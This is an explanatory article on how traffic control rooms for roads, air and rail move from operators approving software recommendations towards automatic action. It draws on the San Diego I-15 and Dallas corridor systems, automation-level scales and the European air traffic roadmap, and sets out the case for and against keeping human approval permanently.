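# From human-confirmed AI recommendations to automation in traffic management

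## Traffic control rooms and the steps between advice and automation

A traffic management system is the software and procedures a control room uses to direct road, air or rail traffic across a network. The operators who make the decisions are traffic operators on the roads, air traffic controllers and flow managers in aviation, and train dispatchers or signallers on the railway. Computers have long given them maps, counts and alarms. Newer systems, some built on machine learning, also produce recommendations, which are specific, ready-to-use actions such as diverting traffic at a particular exit, holding a departure or sending an express train ahead of a freight train.

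One proposal would require a person to confirm every recommendation the system makes at first, and later let the system carry out some of them by itself. Supporters expect the first stage to produce the trust and evidence that the second needs. Some critics would keep human approval permanently, and others doubt that approving recommendations one by one achieves much. Much of the dispute depends on what a wrong recommendation can damage and what happens when the operator does not respond.

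### What operators do, and what software recommends

California's transport department, Caltrans, runs twelve district control rooms for the state's highways, eleven of them round the clock. In Caltrans' *Traffic Operations Manual* (2026), operators mostly gather information and pass it on. They look for crashes on cameras and in the highway patrol's dispatch log, alert crews and neighbouring agencies, and put messages on roadside signs. Some centres have software that compares traffic flow at successive detectors and raises an alarm at a sudden change. Ordinary rush-hour congestion can set it off, so Caltrans treats the alarm only as a hint. When an emergency shuts a highway completely, staff must also work out an alternative route with the police and field crews, and occasionally with the local engineers who can change the traffic signals along it.

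Software has been proposing such routes for more than a decade. The Federal Highway Administration's *Elements of Business Rules and Decision Support Systems within Integrated Corridor Management* describes a system on the US-75 motorway in Dallas that went into operation in 2013. The agencies along the corridor had agreed on a set of response plans, which eventually numbered more than 400. Software selected a plan using thresholds for blocked lanes, speed and queue length, and a coordinator decided whether to put it into effect. A system on Interstate 15 in San Diego followed in 2014. It ran a detailed traffic simulation in real time to forecast how alternative strategies would affect the corridor. *San Diego I-15 Demonstration Integrated Corridor Management System* (Dion and Skabardonis, 2015) reports that the system could carry out a strategy automatically or after the relevant operators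 had approved it.

Recommending plans therefore predates the current wave of AI. Unlike the Dallas rules, a learned model can propose a plan for a situation no committee wrote down beforehand. This makes the model attractive, but it also makes its proposals harder to check.

Air traffic controllers keep individual aircraft apart, minute by minute. Flow managers look hours ahead and match the number of flights to the capacity of airports and airspace by delaying departures or routing traffic around storms. Software can propose actions for either job. In *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a National Research Council panel called for decision aids to help controllers resolve conflicts between aircraft and space them for landing.

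Railway dispatchers or signallers set the routes of trains and, when some run late, decide which goes first through a junction. One late train can delay many others, and the number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of trains, so the problem suits optimisation software. In March 2026 the British train operator Avanti West Coast began a one-year trial of such software on its Anglo-Scottish and North Wales routes, as reported in Railway News' *Avanti West Coast Tests CFMS Digital Optimisation One-Year Trial* (2026). Avanti does not signal its trains, so signallers at Network Rail, which owns the track, would still have to set the routes for any change of order at a junction.

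### Moving traffic and preventing collisions

A system that optimises flow searches for the plan with the least delay. Control rooms mostly leave preventing collisions to a separate protection layer, which consists of equipment or procedures that block dangerous states regardless of what the system recommends.

Railways have the strictest safeguard. Interlocking equipment holds a signal at red unless the points ahead are locked in position and no conflicting route is in force. If an optimiser proposes sending two trains across the same junction at once, the interlocking will admit one and hold the other, and the mistake delays a train by some minutes. When the interlocking fails and staff authorise movements by voice, there is much less to stop them from acting on the same poor advice.

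Road junctions have something similar on a small scale. A conflict monitor in the roadside cabinet checks the signal lamps and switches the junction to flashing signals if crossing streams get a green light together. Bad signal timings in a diversion plan will therefore produce a queue but not conflicting greens. But the monitor covers only its own junction, so it cannot stop a plan that sends lorries towards a low bridge, or one whose queue backs up onto the motorway just past a blind bend.

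The protection layer is weakest in aviation. Airliners carry collision-avoidance equipment that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It works in the last moments, after air traffic control has failed to keep the two apart, and does not prevent a controller from giving a bad instruction. The consequences of accepting a bad recommendation therefore depend on which operator receives it. A flow manager who accepts a needless ground delay makes passengers wait, while a controller who accepts a faulty solution to a conflict may put two aircraft on converging paths, with only the collision-avoidance equipment left to keep them apart.

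*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes the general design, which engineers call run time assurance. A complex controller, such as a neural network, produces commands that nobody can fully verify in advance. A simpler monitor that engineers fully understand checks each command and alters it only where it would break a safety constraint. In the paper's example, the complex controller is replaced by a human pilot. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, an automatic system rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. Hobbs and Li credit this system with saving 13 pilots. The monitor has no model of good flying, much as a railway interlocking has no model of punctuality. Such a monitor makes an unverified optimiser tolerable, but it protects only against the hazards written into its constraints.

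The 1998 panel on air traffic control made a similar distinction. It recommended a high degree of automated decision-making for tasks with little uncertainty and risk, but advised that for other tasks automation should at most suggest a preferred action.

### Levels and functions of automation

The usual vocabulary for these degrees of automation comes from underwater robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated submersibles and their mechanical arms, Sheridan and Verplank devised a scale for dividing work between person and computer. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) gives a later version, paraphrased below.

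| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does all the work |
| 2 | Lists the possible actions |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then carries it out |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only on request |
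| 9 | Acts, and decides for itself whether to tell the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, whatever the person does |

The software, the suggestion and the operator can all stay the same when a system moves from level 5 to level 6, but an unanswered suggestion now takes effect instead of lapsing. Engineers call level 5 management by consent. Level 6 is a form of management by exception, since the operator steps in only when something looks wrong.

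When an operator is busy elsewhere, a good action therefore does not happen under consent, while a bad one goes ahead unexamined under exception. Waiting for approval is itself dangerous when a queue is growing towards a blind bend or smoke is filling a tunnel, so consent is not always the safer arrangement.

A single scale also lumps together very different kinds of work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting, each of which can have its own level of automation. On a motorway, detectors and cameras collect the data, and software infers that there has been a crash. Either a person or software can then choose a diversion, and either can change the signs. A control room can automate the first two functions and leave the choice of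 diversion to a person, or let a person choose and have software change the signs.

Full automation of all four functions is already routine in some places. Many Californian on-ramps have meters, traffic signals that release vehicles onto the highway at a controlled rate. In their traffic-responsive mode, the meters compare measured flow, occupancy and speed with set thresholds and adjust the rate automatically. Some control systems forecast demand for each interval, usually 30 seconds. No operator could usefully approve each change, and a bad change makes drivers wait briefly on the ramp.

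The effect of errors also depends on which function is automated. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research in which aids for acquiring and analysing information improved people's performance even when they were right only about 70 percent of the time. The paper argues that when decisions and actions are automated, more depends on whether the person trusts the system to the right degree. An operator can still interpret flawed information before a decision is made, but automating the decision removes that step.

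Another criticism of the ten levels, made by the STS Roundtable, a network concerned with the joint design of work and technology, is that they cover only cases where more automation must mean less human control. Sheridan himself wrote in 2000 that he was surprised how seriously people had taken the level descriptions. The criticism is fair, and *Flight to the Future* partly addresses it by separating autonomy from authority. Autonomous equipment does a great deal after little initial input. Equipment with authority does things that the operator cannot override. For example, pilots of the Airbus A320 can escape its limits on extreme manoeuvres only by switching off flight computers. An interlocking has great authority over a very narrow matter. A traffic optimiser could run for hours unaided and still have no authority, because an operator can cancel whatever it does.

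The old scale still works well for the narrower question of who must act before a recommendation takes effect. More scales of this general kind have since appeared, including Europe's roadmap for air traffic automation and the European aviation regulator's levels for AI.

### Four modes for a control room

Four modes cover the arrangements that matter for a system that issues recommendations.

- **Shadow mode:** the system produces recommendations on live data, but nobody acts on them.
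- **Confirmation mode:** nothing the system recommends takes effect until an operator approves it. Other names are semi-automated mode and management by consent, and it corresponds to level 5.
- **Veto mode:** the system acts after a set time unless an operator stops it, as at level 6.
- **Automatic mode:** the system acts at once, while the operator supervises and can intervene.

Shadow mode does not fit on the scale, because the software works as it would at level 4 but advises nobody. Automatic mode is closest to level 7, except that the operator can still reverse the decision. *Flight to the Future* describes level 7 as leaving the operator informed but unable to influence the decision.

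Hobbs and Li use a coarser division. A human is "in the loop" when no action happens without approval, and "on the loop" when the machine acts independently under supervision. They consider approval suitable for separate decisions with long intervals between them, and supervision suitable where humans may decide too slowly. By that test, a motorway diversion could plausibly wait for approval, but ramp metering could not. One control room can use both modes, so the terms are better applied to individual functions than to the room as a whole.

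### Trust, reliance and automation bias

In every mode except shadow mode, the outcome depends partly on how much the operator trusts the system. Trust is an attitude, and Hobbs and Li adopt a standard definition of it as the belief that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system's advice or action stand. Akash and colleagues divide this behaviour into compliance, which is agreeing to a recommendation, and a narrower kind of reliance, which is leaving an automated action alone. Compliance applies in confirmation mode, and the narrower kind of reliance applies in the veto and automatic modes.

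Operators' use of automation may not reflect their opinion of it. Hobbs and Li note that operators with too much to do may rely on automation more. A dispatcher with six late trains may approve a plan she doubts because she has no time to make another, and her approval would look the same in a log as a satisfied user's.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability in the current situation. A diversion tool might be excellent for weekday crashes but poor on the night of a stadium concert, and an operator with calibrated trust would treat its advice differently in each case. People who trust a system too much depend on it where it performs badly, while those who trust it too little leave it unused where it would help. According to Hobbs and Li, people often assume at first that automation is perfect, then quickly lose faith in it after a mistake.

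Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence that it is wrong. For example, an operator exhibits automation bias by approving a diversion even though a camera shows the route under water. Approving a diversion that turns out badly is not automation bias if every camera and report supported it.

### A crash on the motorway

Suppose that at 17:10 a crash blocks one lane of a motorway. Speeds fall below 30 mph and the queue grows to seven-tenths of a mile, while traffic on the frontage road alongside still moves at more than 20 mph. Under the Dallas rules described by the Federal Highway Administration, the response to these conditions is a short diversion onto the frontage road. At 17:13 the system recommends new text on three message signs and longer green lights along the frontage road. The clock times are illustrative.

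In shadow mode the system only records its recommendation. The operator, who does not see it, finds the crash on camera, phones the city about the signals and changes the signs at 17:21. If the operator misses the crash, the queue grows. Engineers can later compare the system's recommendation with the operator's actions, but they cannot tell from the record how drivers would have responded to the recommendation had it been used.

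In confirmation mode, the recommendation appears on the operator's screen at 17:13. The operator looks at the crash and the frontage road on camera and approves the recommendation at 17:15, and the system changes the signs and signals within seconds. If nobody responds, the system changes nothing. An unanswered recommendation needs an expiry time because traffic on the frontage road may have slowed to below 20 mph by 17:30, and the rule behind the plan would then no longer apply.

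Two minutes is optimistic where several bodies share control of the roads. In San Diego, the state ran the motorway's message signs and ramp meters while three cities ran the signals on the main roads beside it, according to the project's full report, *I-15 ICM Demonstration*. On Ireland's M50 motorway, either the police or the roads agency, TII, may decide on a diversion in consultation with the other agencies. The agencies have shortened the discussion by agreeing on a set of diversion routes in advance, each with an action plan that may include police at critical junctions and changes to traffic lights.

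In veto mode, the same recommendation appears at 17:13 with a two-minute countdown, and the system acts at 17:15 unless the operator stops it. If the operator is paying attention and agrees with the plan, the result is the same as in confirmation mode, including the start time. But if the operator is on the phone about a second crash, the diversion starts even though nobody has looked at the frontage road. A ten-second countdown would be too short to check two cameras, while a ten-minute countdown would lose most of the time that automation was meant to save.

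In automatic mode, the signs change at 17:13. The operator receives a notice and can cancel the diversion. If nobody responds, the diversion stays in place until the system detects normal conditions, which in Dallas meant no blocked lanes, speeds above 30 mph and a queue of less than half a mile. Cancelling restores the signs, but by then some drivers will already have left the motorway.

If a burst water main has also flooded the frontage road half a mile beyond the last working detector, the recommendation is wrong, and the system has no data showing the flood. In shadow mode the error harms nobody. In confirmation mode the operator can catch it while the recommendation is waiting, if a camera covers the spot and the operator looks. In veto mode the operator has only until 17:15 to catch it, and in automatic mode the first cars may reach the water before anyone has checked.

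Other errors would not show on camera. The trade publication Intertraffic gives the example of deciding whether to protect local communities from rat-running, where drivers cut through side streets to avoid a queue. It presents such choices as matters of judgement more than calculation. The conflict monitors along the frontage road would not detect either problem, because none of the signals is showing a conflicting green.

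## The case for human confirmation first and automation later

When a control room installs a new system, nobody knows how often it will recommend something harmful, or under what conditions. Supporters of staged adoption therefore want a person to review every recommendation until this is clearer. For example, if the system recommends diverting traffic onto a flooded frontage road, an operator who checks a camera before approving the diversion can keep drivers off it.

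### Why approval comes first

Human approval limits the harm an unproven system can do. Suppose that one recommendation in 20 is bad and that operators reject or correct half of the bad ones. Then only one recommendation in 40 is both bad and put into effect. If engineers later improve the system until one recommendation in 400 is bad, operators who still catch half will stop one bad recommendation in every 800, and every good one will still have to wait for an operator to read it.

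A simple comparison makes the argument more exact. Let *b* be the share of recommendations that are bad, *c* the catch rate, *H* the average harm that a bad plan does, and *w* the average cost of waiting for approval. Approval pays for itself as long as

*b* × *c* × *H* > *w*

As engineers correct the system, *b* falls, and at some point waiting for approval does more harm than approval prevents. This point differs by action. Approval may never justify the delay for ramp metering, but it may remain worthwhile for years for diversions. The argument therefore supports automating one type of action at a time, and a single switchover date for the whole control room is hard to defend. The comparison omits good plans that operators wrongly reject, which weaken the case for approval. It also requires a reliable estimate of *b*, which is a separate statistical problem.

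Supporters also expect that approving recommendations will teach operators how the system behaves. An operator who has read a hundred recommended diversions and watched the traffic after each may learn which situations the system handles badly. She will need that knowledge in veto or automatic mode, when she has to decide quickly whether to step in.

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 18 senior practitioners. One of them, a consultant who works on autonomous underwater vehicles for energy companies, made a version of this argument. In his view, engineers make a system robust step by step, and people gain confidence in it and then trust it as a result. He also described a team that extended a vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. During a later trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the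 third obstacle and triggered its own kill switch. His story supports testing again before each extension, but it has less bearing on whether people learn anything from approving individual actions.

Finally, approval produces a record. Approved plans take effect, unlike plans in shadow mode, so engineers can compare the forecast with the traffic that followed. Rejections are useful too, especially if operators give a reason. If operators rejected the same detour three times because lorries cannot make a turn, that would suggest a rule needs changing. But a rejected plan never runs, so nobody finds out whether the operator was right. And because operators approve the plans that look best to them, good results among approved plans are weak evidence of how the system would perform without them.

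### Confirmation mode step by step

The San Diego system on Interstate 15 is a well-documented example of the whole procedure. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) chose the corridor, along with US-75 in Dallas, to demonstrate how freeways, city streets and public transport could be managed together. The regional planning body, SANDAG, led the work on a 21-mile stretch with Caltrans, three cities and two transit agencies. Engineers and operators wrote the rules that generated the plans, and a traffic simulation compared the plans. No part of the system learned from data as a neural network does. A control room could replace the rules with a learned model and keep the rest of the procedure.

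The procedure starts with an event, which may come from the highway patrol's log, Caltrans or an operator. The system can also create one when traffic differs enough from the usual pattern for that day and hour. An operator must confirm the event before planning begins, so people decide first whether there is a problem and later whether to accept the proposed solution.

Next the system checks which equipment is available, excluding, for example, a message sign showing a child-abduction alert or a traffic signal under repair. It searches to either side of the event for detours and discards those with too many congested stretches or unavailable signals. It then assembles several plans from what remains, each of which might combine new signal timings along a detour, a different rate at a ramp meter and a message on the freeway signs. The agencies had approved these strategies and routes beforehand,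 according to USDOT's *Demonstrating Integrated Corridor Management in San Diego* (2021), so the software was choosing and combining measures that people had already accepted in principle.

A setting called the response posture determines how aggressive a plan may be, based on the expected impact of the event and the amount of traffic. A crash that closes one freeway lane has medium impact, and at rush hour it justifies an aggressive response, such as a sign telling drivers to leave the freeway and take a named road. Closing two lanes has high impact, but on a quiet weekend it justifies only a moderate response, such as longer green lights in one direction. For a small event in light traffic, the posture is conservative, and the system might only raise the rate at a ramp meter slightly. Operators could set how far from the event the system would look for usable equipment under each posture.

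The system then simulates each plan over the next 60 minutes, vehicle by vehicle, together with the option of doing nothing. To estimate how many people will be travelling and where, it compares live counts with a library of past traffic for 11 kinds of day, including ordinary Fridays, rainy weekdays and Christmas. It multiplies the delay per vehicle by the number of people on board, so that a full bus counts for more than a lone driver. Each plan's score is the percentage of delay it removes:

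score = 100 × (delay if nothing changes − delay under the plan) ÷ delay if nothing changes

Dion and Skabardonis describe a crash that was likely to block four northbound lanes for three hours. The system simulated five plans. The best would have reduced delay by 0.29 percent, and two others would have increased it by 3.87 and 5.20 percent. There is a strong case for simulating plans before showing them to anyone, because a plausible-looking diversion can easily increase delay.

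The engineers had difficulty presenting the winning plan. They first expressed its score in person-hours, then as a mark from 0 to 100, and finally as a percentage, because users had trouble relating the earlier figures to real improvements. They also initially added up delay across the entire corridor, which made the effect of most plans look tiny, and operators often disregarded them. The engineers then counted only delay in a box around the event and on other roads where drivers would notice a difference. This change was reasonable, but it could raise a plan's score without improving the plan, so a higher acceptance rate afterwards would not have shown that the recommendations had improved.

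In San Diego, the system sent each agency the part of the plan that affected its own equipment, and every agency had to approve. A single refusal stopped the plan or put it on hold. If four agencies each independently accepted 90% of plans, about two-thirds of the plans would go through. Where silence counts as refusal, an operator who is too busy to respond can also hold up the plan.

Once all the agencies agree, the system sends commands to the signals, meters and signs. Detectors measure how traffic responds, and at the next evaluation the system keeps the plan or draws up a new one. A separate application stores the forecasts so engineers can compare them with measured travel times. From February to October 2014, the San Diego agencies usually met every week to review recent events and change the settings. They met less often after that.

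### San Diego's move away from manual approval

After the launch in San Diego in March 2013, operators spent two months receiving notices of events and exploring the system without having to make decisions. In May and June they practised authorising commands, but the system did not send them to signals or signs. In July and August, the operators' approvals began to change real signals and signs. Most users had two hours of training in March and another two in late May or early June.

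The exercise in May and June fell between shadow mode and confirmation mode. Operators made decisions about live traffic, but their approvals had no effect, so mistakes harmed nobody. This was a low-risk way to find confusing screens and get operators used to the job. However, operators may approve more freely when they know that nothing will happen than when they are responsible for any resulting queue.

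Technical tests began in October 2013 and included 30 days of continuous operation in January 2014. The Federal Highway Administration dates the entire testing period from March 2013 to January 2014 and full operation from February 2014. Dion and Skabardonis date the official activation to March 2014, after the last acceptance tests. At that point every plan needed manual approval, and the system would carry out only plans predicted to cut delay by at least 25 percent.

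From then on, whether an action needed approval depended on the type of equipment. The software offered four defaults for each type. Equipment marked "unavailable" stayed out of every plan. Under "deny on timeout" (confirmation mode), the system could use the equipment only if an operator agreed in time. Under "approve on timeout" (veto mode), it could use the equipment unless an operator refused in time. "Auto approve" let the system act without asking. A plan could go ahead only when all its parts were approved, so one that combined a ramp meter on "auto approve" with a sign on "deny on timeout" would still have waited for the sign's operator.

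The agencies made these choices themselves. They had negotiated an operational framework that set the conditions for using each agency's equipment, and staff could then enter the defaults. A four-month plan laid out how they would loosen them:

- The initial deployment would use "deny on timeout", so that all operators reviewed the recommendations.
- "Approve on timeout" would come next, with each city's signals still under separate control, followed by signal changes coordinated across city boundaries.
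- Automatic approval would come after that, though Caltrans operators would go on reviewing messages for the freeway signs.
- In the last phase the system would also change ramp metering outside peak hours, depending on public and media awareness.

The first of these changes came in March 2014, the month of the official activation, when "approve on timeout" replaced "deny on timeout". A recommendation now counted as approved if the operator didn't respond in time. The agencies then introduced automatic responses gradually. In their lessons from the project, Dion and Skabardonis recommended that changes to signals and ramp meters should ideally be automatic, but noted that messages on signs generally require an operator's approval. One plausible reason is that engineers can reverse a poor signal timing within minutes, while a driver who has followed a sign off the freeway cannot easily get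 back.

The quick change of default cannot have rested on much experience since activation. In the first week of April, with the threshold still at 25 percent, no event led the system to draw up plans at all. Dion and Skabardonis counted events in 14 sample periods of roughly one or two weeks, including these:

| Period | Events in Caltrans' own system | Events for which the corridor system drew up plans | Simulated options, including doing nothing | Threshold |
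|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–9 April 2014 | 46 | 0 | – | 25% |
| 8–20 May 2014 | 95 | 60 | – | 18% |
| 6–17 June 2014 | 100 | 30 | – | 8% |
| 31 January–13 February 2015 | 123 | 63 | 311 | 8% |
| 2–15 May 2015 | 144 | 39 | 209 | 6% |

Across all 14 periods, the system drew up plans for 440 events. In the ten periods with simulation figures, it evaluated 2,115 options for 335 events, or about six per event. The counts do not separate plans that ran automatically from plans that an operator approved, but few of either kind took effect. Most scores lay between −5 and +5, below even the lowest threshold. On 25 March 2015, for example, the system produced plans ten times in two hours for one incident in Escondido. The best score was 3.9 percent, below the 7 percent threshold, so no plan took effect.

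The threshold stopped most plans before an operator's approval could matter. The agencies lowered it from 25 to 18 and then to 8 percent during May 2014, and to 7 and then 6 percent the following spring. Some team members did not want to lower it further because they feared that frequent interventions would disrupt the corridor. Because so few plans took effect, San Diego offers little evidence on whether approving recommendations builds well-founded trust.

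It offers better evidence for keeping a record. In April 2014 the engineers fixed a bug in the system's score calculation. In October they lengthened the minimum time a plan must run from 15 to 22 minutes, because a second event could displace the first before the first event's plan had finished. In November they corrected a more serious fault. Few cars pass the downstream detectors after a crash, and the freeway database often wrongly classified detectors with these low counts as broken. The system then replaced the real readings with historical traffic data, and its scores swung suddenly.

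Engineers could have found that fault in shadow mode, since it showed in the scores whether or not anybody approved the plans. Instead, it was discovered eight months after silence began to count as approval. Staged adoption should correct such faults before letting plans proceed without explicit approval. The high thresholds probably kept the consequences small.

In December 2014 the agencies planned a different kind of staged rollout. They temporarily changed the definition of a low-impact event so that the system would respond to small disturbances more often, and planned to add its functions one at a time. The system would at first only send information to the region's 511 traveller service, then also change traffic signals, then ramp metering, and finally freeway signs. A wrong phone alert does much less damage than a wrong detour sign, so this order fits the idea of starting with the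 actions whose errors do the least harm.

USDOT later concluded that the system had helped managers deal with crashes, sporting events and bad weather, although it was activated only a few times during the evaluation. In modelling done after the launch, journeys were shorter and more reliable, and the benefits were well above the costs. USDOT also warned other regions that the agencies had needed time to trust each other and the software. That is consistent with the case for starting with human confirmation and automating later, but much of the work consisted of meetings and agreements, which a region would need with or without human confirmation.

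### Dallas and the later Californian corridors

In Dallas, one coordinator from the transit agency, DART, approved plans and passed them to the other agencies to carry out. One person could make the decision because the agencies had agreed on the contents of the plans in committee long before any crash. In San Diego, each agency had a say in every plan as it came up, which gave local staff more control but created more places for a plan to stall.

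Dallas also developed its system in stages, but these gave the coordinator more information without changing the coordinator's authority. Staff began by working manually with the agreed plans. Engineers then added live data, and later a model that forecast conditions 30 minutes ahead. The agencies kept writing and revising plans from experience, so they had the benefit of a record without moving towards automatic action. This weakens one part of the argument for automating in stages, because a control room can learn from its decisions even if it never intends to automate them.

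The Federal Highway Administration points out that the coordinator will rely on the software less if it regularly proposes plans that agreements between the agencies rule out. Approving recommendations can teach operators to ignore a system as well as to trust it. In a staged programme, a clumsy first version may therefore make operators less willing to use a better second version.

California built on the San Diego experience in its Connected Corridors programme, starting with Interstate 210 near Los Angeles. Caltrans' *I-210 Connected Corridors Pilot Project* lists the system's tasks as evaluating strategies, recommending courses of action and helping transportation managers make better decisions. By that description, managers decide whether to act on the software's recommendations, as in Dallas. Shortly before the launch, the trade publication Government Technology reported that the pilot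 would also check whether the rules were accurate, whether the agreements between agencies covered everything necessary, and what skills operators needed.

The next problem was what to do when two corridors need plans at the same time. *Multiple ICM Management* (Patire and Dion, 2022) proposed that software compare at least three options at every decision point: keeping the current plan, returning to the usual timings for that hour, and switching to a different response plan. ICM stands for integrated corridor management, the general name for systems like the one in San Diego. Each option gets a scorecard based on a forecast of roughly the next 30 to 45 minutes. Shorter forecasts would be little use, since traffic signals alone can take one to six minutes to settle into new timings.

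Patire and Dion's worked example shows how requiring approval can cause problems when a plan affects more than one corridor. One corridor is already running a plan when a more serious incident occurs on another. The best plan for the second corridor scores +6, but it needs equipment that the first corridor is using. The best compatible combination scores +5 for the second corridor and −1 for the first, for a total of +4. A manager responsible only for the first corridor might well refuse a recommendation that harms her own traffic, and under San Diego's rule, her refusal would block the better plan for the region. Patire and Dion recommend an integrated regional system that can weigh such combinations together. If operators have to approve its choices, they will need to see the regional score, and their agencies will need to agree beforehand that it can outweigh the local one.

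### Staged adoption in current plans

European air traffic management has the most explicit timetable. The SESAR Joint Undertaking (SESAR JU), the European partnership responsible for modernising air traffic management, plans to hand over work gradually as the controller's role changes. SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap* gives these roles above level 0:

| Level | Name of the human role | Division of work |
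|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enhanced decision-maker | Automation gives an overview of the feasible options, and the human makes every decision |
| 2 | Director | Automation works out the best solution; the human improves it where necessary and has the final say |
| 3 | Supervisor | The human chooses which tasks or aircraft automation handles, and can override it |
| 4 | Safeguarder | The system runs by itself under human supervision |

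Level 2 is close to confirmation mode, except that the controller is supposed to improve a solution as well as accept or refuse it. Level 3 resembles automatic mode for selected aircraft. A controller might hand over a few aircraft in steady flight and keep the ones near a thunderstorm. The roadmap has no level that corresponds to veto mode, which seems sensible because a controller may be talking to another pilot when a countdown ends.

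When a level 4 system detects that it may leave its operating envelope, the conditions engineers designed it for, it suggests falling back to level 3 or below. This fallback works only if the system detects the limit in time and the controller is ready to take over, and a controller who has supervised for years may have had little practice.

SESAR JU's timetable for automation is slow. It expects European air traffic management to be at level 0 in 2030, with machine learning gradually entering flow management, air traffic control and airport operations. It aims for level 2 in 2035 and for level 4 in certain phases of flight by 2045. The decade between level 2 and level 4 leaves time to gather experience, but a system will not necessarily be ready by the planned date. SESAR JU says automation should handle situations at least as well as a system with a human involved. It also wants controllers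 to take part in the design from the start and developers to test systems repeatedly with end users.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), written by a research group with members from electricity, rail and aviation, recommends a similar path but ties it to evidence. It describes three ways of dividing the work. In the most cautious, AI gathers and interprets information and may suggest decisions, but the operator carries out every action. In a joint arrangement, both can decide and act, so each needs information about what the other is doing. In the most automated, the operator directs a set of simple autonomous functions and would ideally not need to step in. If something fails, the system must return detailed control to the operator.

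The group's worked example is GridOptions, a tool that helps operators of an electricity transmission network prevent overloaded lines, and it works in the most cautious of these ways. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want control rooms to introduce such tools incrementally, so that operators can learn, develop trust and stay motivated. They would explore more advanced arrangements only after the current version has been sufficiently shown to be reliable, robust and explainable. GridOptions has not yet completed these stages, so it is an example only of the starting point.

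GridOptions also differs from the San Diego system by showing operators several plans, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, instead of a single plan to accept or refuse. Choosing between plans takes longer than approving one, but the operator has to think about the trade-offs, which may teach her more. Power network operators have time for this because the tool works up to 24 hours ahead, whereas a dispatcher with a train approaching a junction has minutes. Railways are nonetheless moving in the same direction, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues mention an automatic dispatching assistant at the German railway, Deutsche Bahn. They add that no single division of work suits every field or situation.

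Engineers outside traffic control describe much the same sequence. In March and April 2026, Bosch and colleagues interviewed people in telecommunications, defence, banking, vehicle automation and other fields, mainly about generative AI in software engineering. Nearly all agreed that a human currently approves what the AI does, and many expected people to move into supervision later. An underwater-vehicle consultant wanted humans in the loop at the start and thought that companies could then "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. These are the expectations of people who build and use such systems, and none of them was describing a traffic control room that had completed the change.

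Some interviewees expected to stop earlier on the path to automation, for reasons unrelated to performance. One bank's policy required human approval for every AI system. A specialist in defence surveillance said that national law, not the technology, prevented his organisation from moving people out of direct control of lethal decisions.

Bosch and colleagues reject the idea of a single sequence of stages towards autonomy. Two of them had earlier published a five-level model of that kind, but after the interviews they came to think that it obscured more than it explained. They now propose that the authority given to an AI system should match the safeguards, data, oversight and skills around it, since too much authority creates danger and too little causes needless delay. On this view, a traffic control room that continues to require human confirmation may already have the right arrangement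 for its roads, and the case for automating later holds only for actions where safeguards can be strengthened to match the system's new powers.

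## The case for keeping human approval permanently

Supporters of staged adoption see human approval as necessary only until a system is well understood. Others would keep it however good the system becomes. They want a person to be accountable for each decision, and they doubt that a good record on ordinary days is strong evidence of how the system will perform in exceptional conditions.

The case for staged adoption compares the harm that approval prevents with the harm caused by waiting for it. The same comparison can support keeping approval permanently. Better software makes bad recommendations rarer, but approval can stay worthwhile if each one does great harm or if waiting does very little. Suppose that one recommendation in 1,000 is bad, operators catch half of the bad ones, and each wait adds ten vehicle-hours of delay. Approval is then worthwhile if the average bad recommendation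 does more than 20,000 vehicle-hours' worth of harm. A clumsy detour will almost never do that much, but sending a coach into floodwater could. When staff plan tomorrow's flights this evening, waiting does almost no harm, so approval is worthwhile even if bad plans are rare and fairly harmless.

Permanent human approval therefore makes most sense for actions that could kill people and for plans that can be reviewed hours ahead. It also depends on approvers catching a decent share of errors, which is in doubt because they miss some.

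### What an approver contributes

If a diversion sends a coach into floodwater, the passengers' families will want to know who decided on it. In confirmation mode, the log shows which operator approved the diversion, but in automatic mode the company that built the software, the agency that set its limits and the operator on duty can each blame the others.

Yet agencies already answer for many actions that nobody approves. Caltrans is responsible for the queue at a ramp meter even though no operator signs off each change to the meter. Accountability requires a person with the authority to change or stop the function, and that person can be the manager who authorised it. An approver is closer to the event, but if she lacks the time or information to refuse, this doesn't help and she is mainly there to take the blame.

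Rare events are a better reason to keep human approval. Learned models tend to do worst in situations that are rare in their training data, such as a stadium evacuation or the sudden loss of a bridge. The operator may never have seen one either, but she understands why people are leaving the stadium and can call the police to ask which gates the crowd is using. Newer AI systems can also read a police log or interpret a camera image, so this advantage may shrink. It will be hard to tell when it has gone, because the events that would test it are so rare.

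Some of what an approver knows never reaches the software. A signaller may hear from a driver that a train is losing power on gradients. A flow manager may know that a controller has gone home ill and that his replacement is new to the sector. Agencies can enter some constraints beforehand, as San Diego's did when they marked equipment as unavailable, but they cannot enter news that arrives by phone a minute after the recommendation. In veto mode, such news can affect the decision only if whoever takes the call is free to act before the countdown ends.

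Traffic decisions also determine who bears the delay. Keeping drivers off side streets protects the residents but lengthens the queue on the main road. People may accept this more readily from an official they can complain to than from software. But consent can also come before a crash, as when the San Diego agencies agreed on routes and strategies in advance. A city council can debate a rule in public far more easily than it can examine a decision that an operator made in two minutes. Human approval of each action matters more when no agreed rule covers the case, and those are the cases where control rooms want to use learned models.

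### The National Research Council's advice

In 1998, a National Research Council panel wanted automation to do no more than suggest a preferred action for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. The panel based this limit on the task, regardless of how long the software had been in use. Risk supports a permanent limit, because two aircraft on converging paths are as dangerous in a system's tenth year as in its first. Uncertainty gives weaker support, because experience can reduce it.

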